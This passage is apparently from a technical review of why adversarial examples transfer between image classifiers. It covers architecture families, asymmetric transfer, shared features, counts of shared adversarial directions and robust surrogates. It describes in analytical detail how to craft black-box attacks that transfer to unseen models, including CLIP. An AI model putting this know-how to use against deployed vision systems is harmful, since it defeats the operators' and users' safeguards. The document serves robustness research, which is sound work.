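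The boundary account can also accommodate the pattern, but it needs an added assumption. Waseda and colleagues mapped the decision regions around one photograph of a bird and found areas where two models made different mistakes, even when the models were snapshots of one network taken 20 epochs apart. The area where they made the same mistake was larger when their boundaries lay at similar distances from the image. So the boundaries between wrong classes may also be similar across models, but less so than the boundary around the correct class. This assumption describes where the mistakes fall but doesn't explain why. Only the feature account predicted the relabelling result.

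A further experiment tested whether examples built against several models contain more widely shared features. When Waseda and colleagues added a DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate in the attack on the 5,000 images, same mistakes rose from 426 to 842 and different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. The drop in different mistakes is misleading on its own, because the new attack fooled the ResNet on only 3,012 images instead of 4,586. As a share of those images, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. As a share of the examples that transferred, they fell from 37% to 20%, which still fits the explanation, since the attack had to rely on patterns that both surrogates used.

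### Within and between families

Waseda and colleagues found more transfer within an architecture family than between families. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, had reported the same on a larger scale. They tested examples from each of 18 ImageNet networks, spanning seven families, on the other 17, for a total of 306 ordered pairs. With an iterative attack, transfer was close to 100% between VGGs of different depths, among ResNets and among DenseNets. Transfer from these networks to other families was often much lower. Su and colleagues suggest that one could identify a hidden model's architecture by checking which family's examples fool it.

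The exceptions were VGG-16 and VGG-19, whose adversarial examples transferred well to all the other networks. Su and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the VGG networks' plain convolutional design, which the later networks built on.

The size of the family effect is uncertain. The main comparison used a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, almost five times the 16/255 in the current benchmark, although the pattern also held at 0.1. The networks took images of different sizes, so the experimenters cropped some examples and added a white border to others before testing them. If networks in the same family tend to take images of the same size, these changes would have reduced transfer mainly between families.

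Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred no better within an architecture family than between families. Examples built against a ResNet fooled the other two ResNets 81% of the time on average, and fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet 83%. With only 100 images and such high rates throughout, a modest family effect would have been hard to detect, but one as large as Su and colleagues describe would not.

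Later work supports Su and colleagues' finding. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured transfer between 69 ImageNet networks and found that changing the architecture affected it more than changing the starting weights, learning rate or weight decay. This counts against the idea that training data alone determines what models share. Both the linearity account and the superposition account where the data determine how features are arranged suggested that architecture should matter little.

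The most studied architectural difference is between convolutional networks and transformers. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) compared vision transformers, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks first trained on a much larger image collection. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks, and reported the most successful one. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, with an L-infinity budget of 0.062, or about 16/255.

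| Surrogate | Another model of its group | ViT-L/16 | BiT-R50 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% (ViT-B/16) | – | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| BiT-R50 | 24.9% (BiT-R152) | 8.4% | – | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.7% (ResNet-152) | 18.8% | 55.3% | – |

Adversarial examples transferred much better within a family than between families for the transformers and the ResNets, but not for the BiT models. BiT-R50's examples transferred about as badly to a larger BiT model as to a ResNet. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found good transfer between models of similar structure, and better transfer from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. It suggests that transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns, so attacks on them have to use patterns that convolutional networks also use.

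That explanation attributes transfer to shared features, and the table broadly supports it, but the groups differ in more than architecture. On CIFAR-10, examples from ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-R50 42.5% of the time and the small ResNet-56 only 13.0% of the time, although both targets are convolutional. ResNet-56's own examples fooled BiT-R50 22.5% of the time. BiT-R50 therefore shared more weaknesses with a transformer that had also been trained on the larger collection than with another convolutional network. Training on similar images may matter as much as architecture, although on ImageNet the order was reversed and ResNet-50 was the better surrogate against BiT-R50.

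Image size also affects transfer. The examples from ViT-L/16 had a 90.9% success rate against a smaller transformer that took images of the same size, but only 64.5% against a version of ViT-L/16 that had the same architecture but took larger images.

In the current benchmark, the gap between convolutional networks and transformers depends heavily on the attack. Examples made on ResNet-50 with a plain iterative attack fooled VGG-16 almost five times as often as ViT, but the strongest attack fooled both more than 90% of the time. If ResNet-50 and ViT had learned mostly different non-robust features, no attack on ResNet-50 alone could do so well at the same perturbation budget. It seems more likely that they share many weaknesses but that ResNet-50's gradient usually points towards ones they don't share. Examples also don't always transfer better within an architecture family. One attack designed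 for transformers, run on ViT, fooled the convolutional VGG-16 80.3% of the time but the transformer PiT only 61.3%.

### When A fools B more often than B fools A

Nearly every matrix of transfer rates is asymmetrical. In the ImageNet results of Mahmood and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 43.7% of the time, but those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 only 18.8% of the time. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so under the gradient-alignment account the difference must come from the target model, whose loss rises more if its input gradient is larger.

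A larger gradient also makes a model easier to fool directly, so of any two models, the one that is easier to fool directly should also be easier to fool by transfer. One pair that Su and colleagues discuss fits this prediction. Adversarial examples transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but not in the other direction, and direct attacks needed larger changes to fool VGG-16. Su and colleagues fitted a formula to the most robust networks at each level of accuracy. It gives a change of about 0.026 for VGG-16, which is one of those networks, and 0.023 for a network as accurate as Inception-v2. Inception-v2 is not one of the most robust networks, so it probably needed a change smaller than 0.023.

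The results of Mahmood and colleagues fit less well. They report how much accuracy each network kept under a direct one-step attack on ImageNet, which is a rough guide to fragility:

- ResNet-50 kept 11.8% and ViT-L/16 kept 27.9%, so ResNet-50 should be the easier target of the two, and it was.
- BiT-R50 kept 28.7%, which suggests that it is harder to fool than ResNet-50. Yet ResNet-50 fooled BiT-R50 more than twice as often as BiT-R50 fooled ResNet-50.
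- BiT-R50 and ViT-L/16 kept nearly the same accuracy, so transfer between them should be about equal. It was 8.4% in one direction and 40.0% in the other.

BiT-R50 seems to be a bad surrogate for nearly every target. The gradient-alignment formula doesn't easily explain this, because the surrogate enters it only through the alignment, which is symmetrical when both gradients are taken at the same image. But in an iterative attack, the surrogate's gradients determine the later images at which gradients are measured, so the average alignment can change when surrogate and target swap roles. On CIFAR-10, BiT-R50's gradient at the original image seems unusually unhelpful. A direct one-step attack left the model 66.0% accurate, while the iterative attack reduced its accuracy to zero, so that first gradient was of little use even for attacking BiT-R50 itself.

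Adversarial examples made on VGG transferred well to AlexNet, even though AlexNet was the hardest of the 18 networks to fool with direct attacks, so fragile targets cannot fully explain VGG's success as a surrogate. VGG is also not always the better surrogate, since Wu and colleagues found that examples transferred better from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 than in the other direction. Gradient size probably causes some of the asymmetry between models, but the surrogate must also matter in ways that the cosine between the two models' gradients at the original image does not capture.

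### Do robust networks learn the same features?

If shared features explain transfer, it should help to know when different architectures learn the same features. In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones et al. (2022) compared networks by image inversion, a method from Ilyas and colleagues that alters one image until a network represents it like a second, unrelated image. They then gave the altered image to another network. If that network relies on the same features, it should also represent the altered image like the second one.

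The architectures looked alike when compared in the usual way, on ordinary photographs. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a summary of the work, gives their average similarity as 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. On inverted images, their similarity was quite low. Photographs of dogs contain fur, ears and paws together, so two networks can seem to agree even if one relies on fur and the other on ears. An inverted image separates such features. But as networks became more robust, their similarity on inverted images rose across architectures.

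For ordinary networks, this test is close to a transfer experiment. The inverted image is in effect a targeted adversarial example because the alteration is barely visible, and if another network doesn't represent it in the same way, targeted transfer has failed. The low similarity is therefore consistent with the low targeted transfer rates of plain attacks, but it is hardly independent evidence about why those rates are low.

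The changes in inverted images from robust networks are visible. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows one in which a fish's fins and texture appear. Two robust networks that both respond to visible fins need not respond to the same faint perturbation. The result therefore supports the view that networks share robust features across architectures, but it is weaker evidence about the non-robust features that are supposed to make adversarial examples transfer between models.

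Klabunde and colleagues also tested how far the similarity extends, using four similarity measures and three datasets. On ordinary images, robust networks represented ImageNet more similarly by all four measures, but only one measure showed a clear trend on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) had also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made ResNets and VGGs insensitive to more of the same changes to an image.

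On ordinary images, however, robust networks agreed on the predicted class less often as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the networks agree more. Two networks can extract much the same features and still make different mistakes because their final layers weight those features differently, which is close to what Waseda and colleagues proposed.

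Jones et al. also found that the features of a robust network overlap with those of many ordinary networks, and that the overlap is asymmetrical. This fits the revised feature account of Springer and colleagues, who proposed such an overlap to explain why adversarially trained surrogates can work well against ordinary targets.

### Making two networks use different features

Unlike these studies, which compare networks without altering them, Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, changed how similar two networks' features were and measured the effect on transfer.

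They first tested whether a difference in weights alone affects transfer between two networks. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST with a penalty that forced the weights a set distance apart. Transfer did not depend on that distance. The networks' hidden features remained almost perfectly linearly related, so one network's features could predict the other's. This agrees with the superposition account's point about rotated copies, that very different weights can compute nearly the same thing. A linear relation is looser than a rotation, though, because it can stretch the features and so change how much they overlap.

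Wiedeman and Wang then trained pairs of networks with a penalty on the linear relation itself. For each batch of images, they fitted the best linear prediction of the second network's features from the first's. The quality of the fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the second network's features that the prediction accounts for. (It has no connection with the gradient alignment $R$.) Apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable, the penalty was

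$$-\log(1 - R^2)$$

The penalty is about 4.6 when $R^2$ is 0.99 and 0.9 when $R^2$ is 0.6, so it is largest for networks whose features are nearly interchangeable. In one illustration that reduced each network's features to a single number, $R^2$ was 0.991 for an ordinary pair and 0.605 for a pair trained with the penalty.

The penalty considerably reduced transfer for both one-step and iterative attacks, under both L-infinity and L2 budgets. The reduction was smaller for larger perturbations. Accuracy on clean digits changed little, rising from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional networks and falling from 98.2% to 96.2% for the fully connected ones. So two networks can do the same task about equally well while sharing fewer adversarial examples, as the XOR digits had shown more artificially.

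This is better evidence for the shared-feature accounts than a correlation between existing models, since each comparison kept the task and architecture the same. But it doesn't show which kind of shared feature matters. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the penalty makes the networks learn different non-robust features. It could equally have changed how their features overlap, and it very likely made their input gradients less aligned. Measuring gradient alignment before and after adding the penalty would show whether the penalty works by reducing it. Training new networks on each network's relabelled adversarial examples would show whether the original networks relied on different patterns in the data.

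## How many adversarial directions two models share

A transfer rate measures how often a perturbation that fools one model also fools another. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many independent perturbations of the same image fool both models, and found about 25 for one pair of networks. Later work on transfer often quotes that number.

### Splitting one gradient into many directions

Tramèr and colleagues treated perturbations as independent if they were mutually orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. The most successful of their search methods is called the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), and it treats the loss as a flat slope with input gradient $g$. A perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ then raises the loss by the $\gamma$ needed to change the model's answer if its cosine with $g$ is at least

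$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The method relies on a lemma. In an input space with $d$ dimensions, the largest number of mutually orthogonal unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$ is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

No more than this can fit, because the squared cosines add up to at most 1 and so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. To show that this many do fit, take $k$ perpendicular axes $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and the diagonal between them:

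$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,(e_1 + \dots + e_k)$$

The diagonal $z$ has length 1, and its cosine with every axis is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $\alpha$. If we rotate the axes and $z$ together until $z$ points along the gradient, the angles between them don't change, so the rotated axes $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the vectors we need.

Suppose the gradient has length 2, the budget is 5 and the loss has to rise by 1.5. A step straight along the gradient would raise the loss by $2 \times 5$, or 10, so $\alpha$ is 1.5/10, or 0.15. Since $1/0.15^2$ is 44.4, 44 directions fit. A step along any of the 44 raises the loss by $10/\sqrt{44}$, or 1.51, just above the required 1.5.

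The 2017 preprint has the ratio upside down, which would give a cosine of 6.7 in this example, but no cosine can exceed 1. Its verbal explanation is also reversed, with the number of directions rising with $\gamma$ and falling with the budget. The number actually rises with the square of the budget. With a budget of 10, the same gradient allows 177 directions.

Nobody knows the right $\gamma$ in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image and kept the set with the most perturbations that actually fooled the surrogate. The lemma covers only L2 budgets, and they left the L-infinity version as an open problem.

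### What the search found

The table gives averages per image for MNIST networks with a budget of 5. The fully connected surrogate was a shallower version of its target, and the two convolutional networks had different designs.

| Networks | Search method | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 15.18 | 2.24 |
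| Fully connected | Curved approximation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |

The search based on the curved approximation looks for the best perturbation first, then for the best one at right angles to it. The first was almost exactly the gradient, and the second did not fool the surrogate. This is what a linear loss would produce, because moving at right angles to the gradient would leave the loss unchanged. GAAS finds more directions because it divides the gradient's effect among many perturbations instead of using it all on the first.

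Convex optimisation, which searches inside the image's own linear region, produced examples with a transfer rate of only 17%. It found 47 adversarial directions for the most vulnerable image but few for most others. For 70% of images, none of the directions it found fooled the target model.

The DREBIN malware data required a different method because its features are yes or no. This method ranked a program's features by how much each affected the network's answer, then divided the top ones into groups of at most 10, with roughly equal total effect. The groups had no features in common, so changing one was independent of changing another. For 89% of programs, changing at least one group fooled the surrogate. On average, 42 groups did so, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Changing 10 random features caused no extra errors.

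On MNIST, the number of directions varies widely around the average, with over 200 for the most vulnerable images. If the slope is constant, $\alpha$ is the distance to the boundary divided by the budget, so the boundary must be 0.75 away for 44 directions and within about 0.35 for 200. But the boundary of a similar network was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, which would allow only 9 directions. Halving the distance quadruples the count, so a minority of images close to the boundary probably accounts for much of the average.

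Tramèr and colleagues also sampled random points from the span of the directions, at the full length of 5. With the fully connected networks, these points fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. With the convolutional networks, they fooled the surrogate 80% of the time and the target 63%. The last figure looks odd because only about 15% of the directions fooled that target individually.

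The likely explanation is that mixtures align more closely with the gradient than the individual directions do. If we add 44 of these directions with random weights between 0 and 1, the sum typically has a cosine of about 0.87 with the surrogate's gradient, compared with 0.15 for each direction alone. (The weights were presumably positive. Where the loss is linear, reversing a perturbation that raises the loss lowers it, so a sample with random signs would fail at least half the time.) A random mixture is therefore close to an ordinary one-step attack, and one-step attacks on these networks had transfer rates of 94% and 69%. The 89% and 63% rates mostly measure the same ordinary transfer.

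### The often-quoted 25

The estimate that two models share about 25 adversarial directions on MNIST comes from one pair of small fully connected networks, tested at one large perturbation budget. The convolutional pair in the same study shared about two. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, mentions the 25-dimensional space without saying which networks it came from. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) gives about 25 as the dimension that transferable examples may span, and calls it large.

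The word "dimension" is also a problem, because clipping pixel values makes the perturbations more alike. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped any value outside that range before giving the image to a network. MNIST images are mostly black, and a black pixel can only get brighter, so clipping removes the darkening half of each perturbation in the background and leaves the brightening half. For two unrelated random perturbations of a completely black image, clipping raises the typical cosine from 0 to $1/\pi$, or 0.32, which reduces the angle from 90 degrees to 71.

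Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of perturbations that was still orthogonal after clipping. They conclude that the 2017 dimensions are based on ill-defined subspaces. This is a fair criticism of the counts as measurements of dimension, though vectors can span 25 dimensions without being orthogonal. The networks did misclassify about that many different perturbations per image, but we can't treat those perturbations as independent, and the lemma's limit no longer applies to them.

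### Do large subspaces have to meet?

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer between models because adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect. Both works that repeat the figure of 25 also repeat this explanation.

For unrelated subspaces of the sizes they found, it is false. Take two random 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. A vector in both would have to be a combination of the first 44 basis vectors and also of the second 44, so the 88 vectors together would have to be linearly dependent. Random vectors in 784 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1 as long as there are no more than 784 of them. The two subspaces therefore meet only at zero. In general, subspaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ in a space of $d$ dimensions intersect in

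$$\max(0,\; a + b - d)$$

dimensions, unless something lines them up. Two subspaces of equal size would each need 393 dimensions before they had to share even a line, and the 200 or so directions of the most vulnerable images fall well short of that.

It may be unfair to demand an exact intersection, since a perturbation only needs enough of a component along the target's gradient. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, provide what we need to test the weaker claim. They proved that a random subspace of $k$ dimensions very probably captures close to $\sqrt{k/d}$ or more of the length of any fixed gradient. For 44 dimensions out of 784,

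$$\sqrt{\frac{44}{784}} \approx 0.24$$

Some direction in the surrogate's subspace would have a cosine of 0.24 with the gradient of an unrelated target. If a cosine of 0.15 is enough to fool the target, that direction would fool it. Larger subspaces are more likely to contain such a direction, so in this sense the claim is right.

But an attacker could find that direction only by knowing the target's gradient. The directions the attacker has would typically have cosines of around 0.036 in size with it, and half would be negative. Fewer than one image in a thousand would have a direction that reached 0.15. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the same symmetry for attacks on a model's internal activations. If a second model computes the same function but with its internal space randomly rotated, the attack is as likely to help that model as to harm it.

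Of 44 adversarial directions, 25 transferred between the two fully connected networks. Neither chance nor the size of the subspaces can explain this, so the networks must share something that aligns their sensitive directions.

### What the count adds to gradient alignment

The obvious candidate is gradient alignment, $R$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients of the surrogate and the target, each scaled to length 1. In the lemma's construction, the $k$ directions add up to $\sqrt{k}\,u$. Their average cosine with the target's gradient is therefore

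$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v^\top r_i \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\, v^\top\big(\sqrt{k}\,u\big) \;=\; \frac{R}{\sqrt{k}}$$

To get the average rise in the target's loss, we multiply this by the budget and the length of the target's gradient. The average is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the rise a one-step attack would cause by transfer. It is the same whichever $k$ directions the method picks, so we learn nothing from it beyond the alignment and the length of the target's gradient.

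The number of directions that transfer also depends on how widely the cosines vary around this average. On a flat slope, only the gradient has to lie in the span, and the other 43 dimensions can be anything. If we choose them at random, the cosines with the target's gradient have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1-R^2)/d}$. The table shows how many of 44 directions should then transfer in 784 dimensions. A direction needs a cosine of at least 0.15 to transfer to an equally fragile target, and at least 0.075 to transfer to one that is twice as fragile.

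| Gradient alignment | Average cosine with the target's gradient | Transfer to an equally fragile target | Transfer to a target twice as fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.151 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.136 | 8 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | fewer than 1 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | none | fewer than 1 |

The count is very sensitive to alignment because the method divides the surrogate's gradient into as many directions as it can, each barely strong enough to fool the surrogate. A direction that has any less effect on an equally fragile target will fail to fool it. The count is just as sensitive to the target's fragility. About 25 shared directions could mean that two equally fragile networks have almost identical gradients, or that the gradients agree only moderately and the target is easier to fool than the surrogate.

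The number of adversarial directions two models share is therefore not independent evidence of a shared structure. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) derives a one-dimensional vulnerable subspace shared by two models, assuming only that the cosine between their gradients is positive.

The MNIST numbers may therefore not carry over to larger images. At an alignment of 0.02, within the range Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet, each of 44 directions would have an average cosine of 0.003 with the target's gradient. If the slope were constant, the target's boundary would have to be about 50 times closer than the surrogate's for a typical direction to transfer.

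### Directions that work on many images

The subspaces described so far are each specific to one image, but some directions fool a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) built a perturbation of this kind by going through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the network's answer, they added the smallest extra perturbation that took the image to the decision boundary, then adjusted the result to stay within a size limit.

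They did this for six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10/255. On 50,000 images not used to build the patterns, each pattern changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of its own network's answers and between 39.2% and 74.0% of the other five networks' answers. The pattern built on VGG-19 changed more than half of every network's answers. These figures include images that a network already misclassified, so they are not strictly transfer rates.

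A network can have more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the images, they got five different ones for GoogLeNet, with cosines of no more than 0.1 between them. The five still looked similar, and a cosine of 0.1 would be almost 40 times the chance level for images of this size. The researchers also found that a universal perturbation sends most images to a few dominant labels. If it only pushed images off the manifold of natural images, there would be no obvious reason for most of them to get the same few labels.

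Dohmatob and colleagues explain when a few directions can work on many images. A subspace has to capture a good part of the network's gradient at most of them. Suppose we collect the gradients at many images, scale each to length 1, and take the $k$ directions along which they vary most. If these account for a share $s_k$ of the total variation, then the share of images whose gradient has a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the subspace is at least

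$$1 - \frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

If 20 directions account for 80% of the variation in the gradients, for example, at least 73% of images have a gradient whose cosine with the subspace is 0.5 or more. On those images, an attack confined to the subspace needs to be at most about twice as long as an unrestricted one, provided the loss is nearly linear. In experiments that included a convolutional network trained to tell 0s from 8s in MNIST, one direction accounted for far more variation than any other, and moving images along it alone quickly fooled the networks as the allowed perturbation grew.

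Under the same theory, a small subspace can contain adversarial examples without being special to the network or shared with another one. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an ImageNet attack that changed about 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of roughly 150,000 and succeeded over 98.6% of the time. A random subspace of that size captures only about a tenth of the length of a gradient, but the attack could query the model repeatedly to find out which changes within the subspace helped.

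*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) suggests why the gradients at different images have so much in common. It studied how a network's class scores change as an image moves along the fixed directions in which the decision boundary curves most. Each score followed much the same curve whatever the rest of the image contained, so a pattern that raised the "frog" score for one image raised it for others too. The paper also found that the network depended on these directions to classify ordinary images, so removing its response to them would reduce its accuracy as well as its vulnerability.

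This fits the non-robust-feature account, as does the success of the class-mean shift on MNIST. But many of Jetley and colleagues' curves were roughly symmetrical. In one case, either adding or subtracting the pattern changed the network's classification from bird to frog. If the curve had been a straight slope, one of the two would have increased the network's confidence in the bird class. Gradient alignment could miss such a shared direction, since the gradient along a symmetrical curve is zero at its centre.

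How well universal perturbations transfer depends on how researchers build them. Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, say that these perturbations often transfer poorly between architectures. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a collection of perturbations that transfer across datasets, architectures and tasks. They were built against CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

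### Counts on larger networks

Paiton and colleagues made the most careful recent count for single images. They looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. They kept every pixel value in range throughout the search instead of clipping afterwards. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they found 50 orthogonal directions for each of 100 test images, and stopped there only because finding more would have taken too much computation. A larger WideResNet gave similar results. For over 95% of MNIST images, they found fewer than 30 directions.

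The 50 directions are harder to explain than the 44 on MNIST, because this search does not divide up the gradient. If the boundaries were flat, the shortest perturbation would point at the nearest one, and any direction at right angles to it would run parallel to that boundary. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a perfect search would find at most nine directions, one for each wrong class. The search found 50, which suggests that the boundaries near these images curve, although an imperfect search could leave part of the gradient for later directions. The distances were also short. For the ordinary ResNet-50, a length of 0.5 was enough along each of the first ten directions.

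Adversarial perturbations may be concentrated in a small part of the input space. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a small subspace from a network's trained weights. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while doing the same with a random subspace of equal size reduced it only to 25.42%.

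Neither study tried its directions on a second model. There seems to be no published count of how many orthogonal perturbations of one image fool both a surrogate and a separately trained target when both are modern image networks. The closest work learns one set of directions for a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how many directions two networks share at any one image. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* (Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues, 2024) expresses the perturbation for each image as a weighted sum of universal directions, and reports that the resulting attacks transfer well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* (Liu and Canu, 2025) reports that a set learned on one network also works on others, and attributes this to the distribution of the data. This is better evidence for a common cause than the MNIST counts, because the directions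 have to work across many images as well as across networks.

### Which accounts the counts favour

The gradient-alignment account is the best of the explanations, mainly because it explains the counts without further assumptions. The fully connected pair had the higher ordinary transfer rate and shared 56% of its directions, while the convolutional pair shared 15%. With only two pairs, though, almost any account of transfer could explain why the same pair ranked higher on both measures.

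The success of GAAS gives the linearity account some support. The method computes dozens of directions from a single gradient, and most of them could not have fooled the surrogate if its loss had curved sharply within the budget, as Tramèr and colleagues argued. Convolutional networks had fewer directions and shared fewer of them, which fits their resistance to the class-mean shift. The 50 directions on CIFAR-10 are evidence against extending this pattern to larger networks, at least in its simple form.

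The convolutional result doesn't rule out the boundary account, even though two models with nearly the same boundaries should share most of their adversarial directions. GAAS produces perturbations that barely cross the surrogate's boundary, and under the boundary account, these should transfer badly. The counts could therefore reflect either a large gap between the boundaries or a small one that the perturbations were too short to cross.

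The MNIST counts give little support to the non-robust-feature account, because a single shared feature could produce all 25 directions. The DREBIN result is slightly better evidence. Its 22 shared perturbations changed separate groups of program features, so both networks must have responded to many different parts of the input. But two networks that resembled the same linear classifier would too. The universal perturbations and the learned sets of directions support the account more strongly, because they point to patterns that recur across a dataset. None of these studies measured how features overlap inside the networks, so they are not evidence for or against superposition.

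A better experiment would measure gradient alignment and the distance to each model's decision boundary on the same images, and use them to predict how many adversarial directions should transfer. If the actual count matched the prediction, it would not be evidence that the models share anything beyond aligned gradients. A much higher count would suggest that they share something that can't be measured from the gradient at the original image, such as the curved directions that Jetley and colleagues found.

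## How the surrogate's training changes transfer

A small amount of adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate, even though it also makes the network harder to fool. The two main explanations differ on whether the training changes which features the surrogate uses or only makes its gradient steadier, and so more useful for crafting examples that transfer.

### A little robustness

Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 5. They took 1,000 images, each from a different class, and gave each a different random class as its target. Their attack directly raised the network's score for the target class over 300 steps, using momentum, random resizing and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks predicted the target class.

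| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained with budget 0.1 | Surrogate trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

These rates include images that a target model already assigned to the chosen class, but this is rare with 1,000 classes. Success against every convolutional target peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 and then fell, while success against transformers peaked at a larger budget. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar but less pronounced.

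Examples from ordinary surrogates failed to transfer to targets that were adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

The benefit the boundary account predicts can't explain this result, because it applies only to attacks that stop just past the surrogate's boundary. This attack kept raising the chosen class's score for all 300 steps.

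The position of the peak also depends on the attack. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, adversarial examples from the surrogate trained with budget 1 transferred better to eight of ten targets than those from the surrogate trained with budget 0.1. When they used the class score, the examples from the budget-1 surrogate transferred worse to eight of ten. Both attacks used the same surrogates, so the peak does not simply mark the point at which a network has the most widely shared features.

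### Do the internal features transfer?

Springer and colleagues propose that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network. If so, adversarial examples made to fool a slightly robust network should change a target network's internal features as well as its answer.

They tested this by attacking the surrogate's last layer before classification. They picked 10 images as goals and altered 990 others until the surrogate represented each one like a goal image, again with a budget of 16/255. Then they measured the cosine between a different network's representations of the altered image and the goal image, averaged over all 9,900 pairs. In VGG-16 the average was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a surrogate trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again at a budget of 5. In ViT it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and then fell to 0.09.

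So the internal features follow roughly the same curve as the class predictions. The absolute values mean little, though. In CLIP the average was already 0.53 with an ordinary surrogate, from which only 0.4% of targeted attacks transferred. CLIP may give most pairs of images fairly similar representations.

The bigger problem is that the test makes its altered images with a gradient attack on the surrogate. If slight adversarial training makes the surrogate's gradient a better guide to what fools other models, the images will transfer better even if the surrogate's features haven't changed. The result therefore fits the feature explanation but doesn't favour it over one based on gradients.

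Other evidence counts against the claim by Springer and colleagues that ordinary networks share few features. In the 2026 benchmark of attacks, one targeted attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 made ViT give the chosen class 41.5% of the time. That is more than Springer and colleagues achieved against ViT at the same budget of 16/255 with either robust surrogate in the table. The two studies may have used different versions of ViT, but an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently shares many features with a transformer, and a plain attack does not exploit most of them.

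### Smoothness against alignment

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the rise and fall to the trade-off between smoothness and alignment. Smoothness matters because the surrogate's gradient can change direction as the attack alters the image.

Suppose two surrogates' gradients both start with length 1. The first surrogate's gradient changes by at most 0.1 for each unit the image moves, so after 5 units it has changed by at most 0.5 and turned by at most 30 degrees. The second's can change by 0.5 per unit, so over the same distance it can change by 2.5 and may end up pointing in any direction. An attack on the first surrogate therefore keeps roughly its starting direction, and any alignment it had with the target tends to last.

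Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by $\sigma$, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction at an input, averaged over many inputs. A lower $\sigma$ means a smoother model. To show why adversarial training lowers it, they assume that the loss is at a minimum at the training image. The most that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can then raise the loss is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y) - J(x, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

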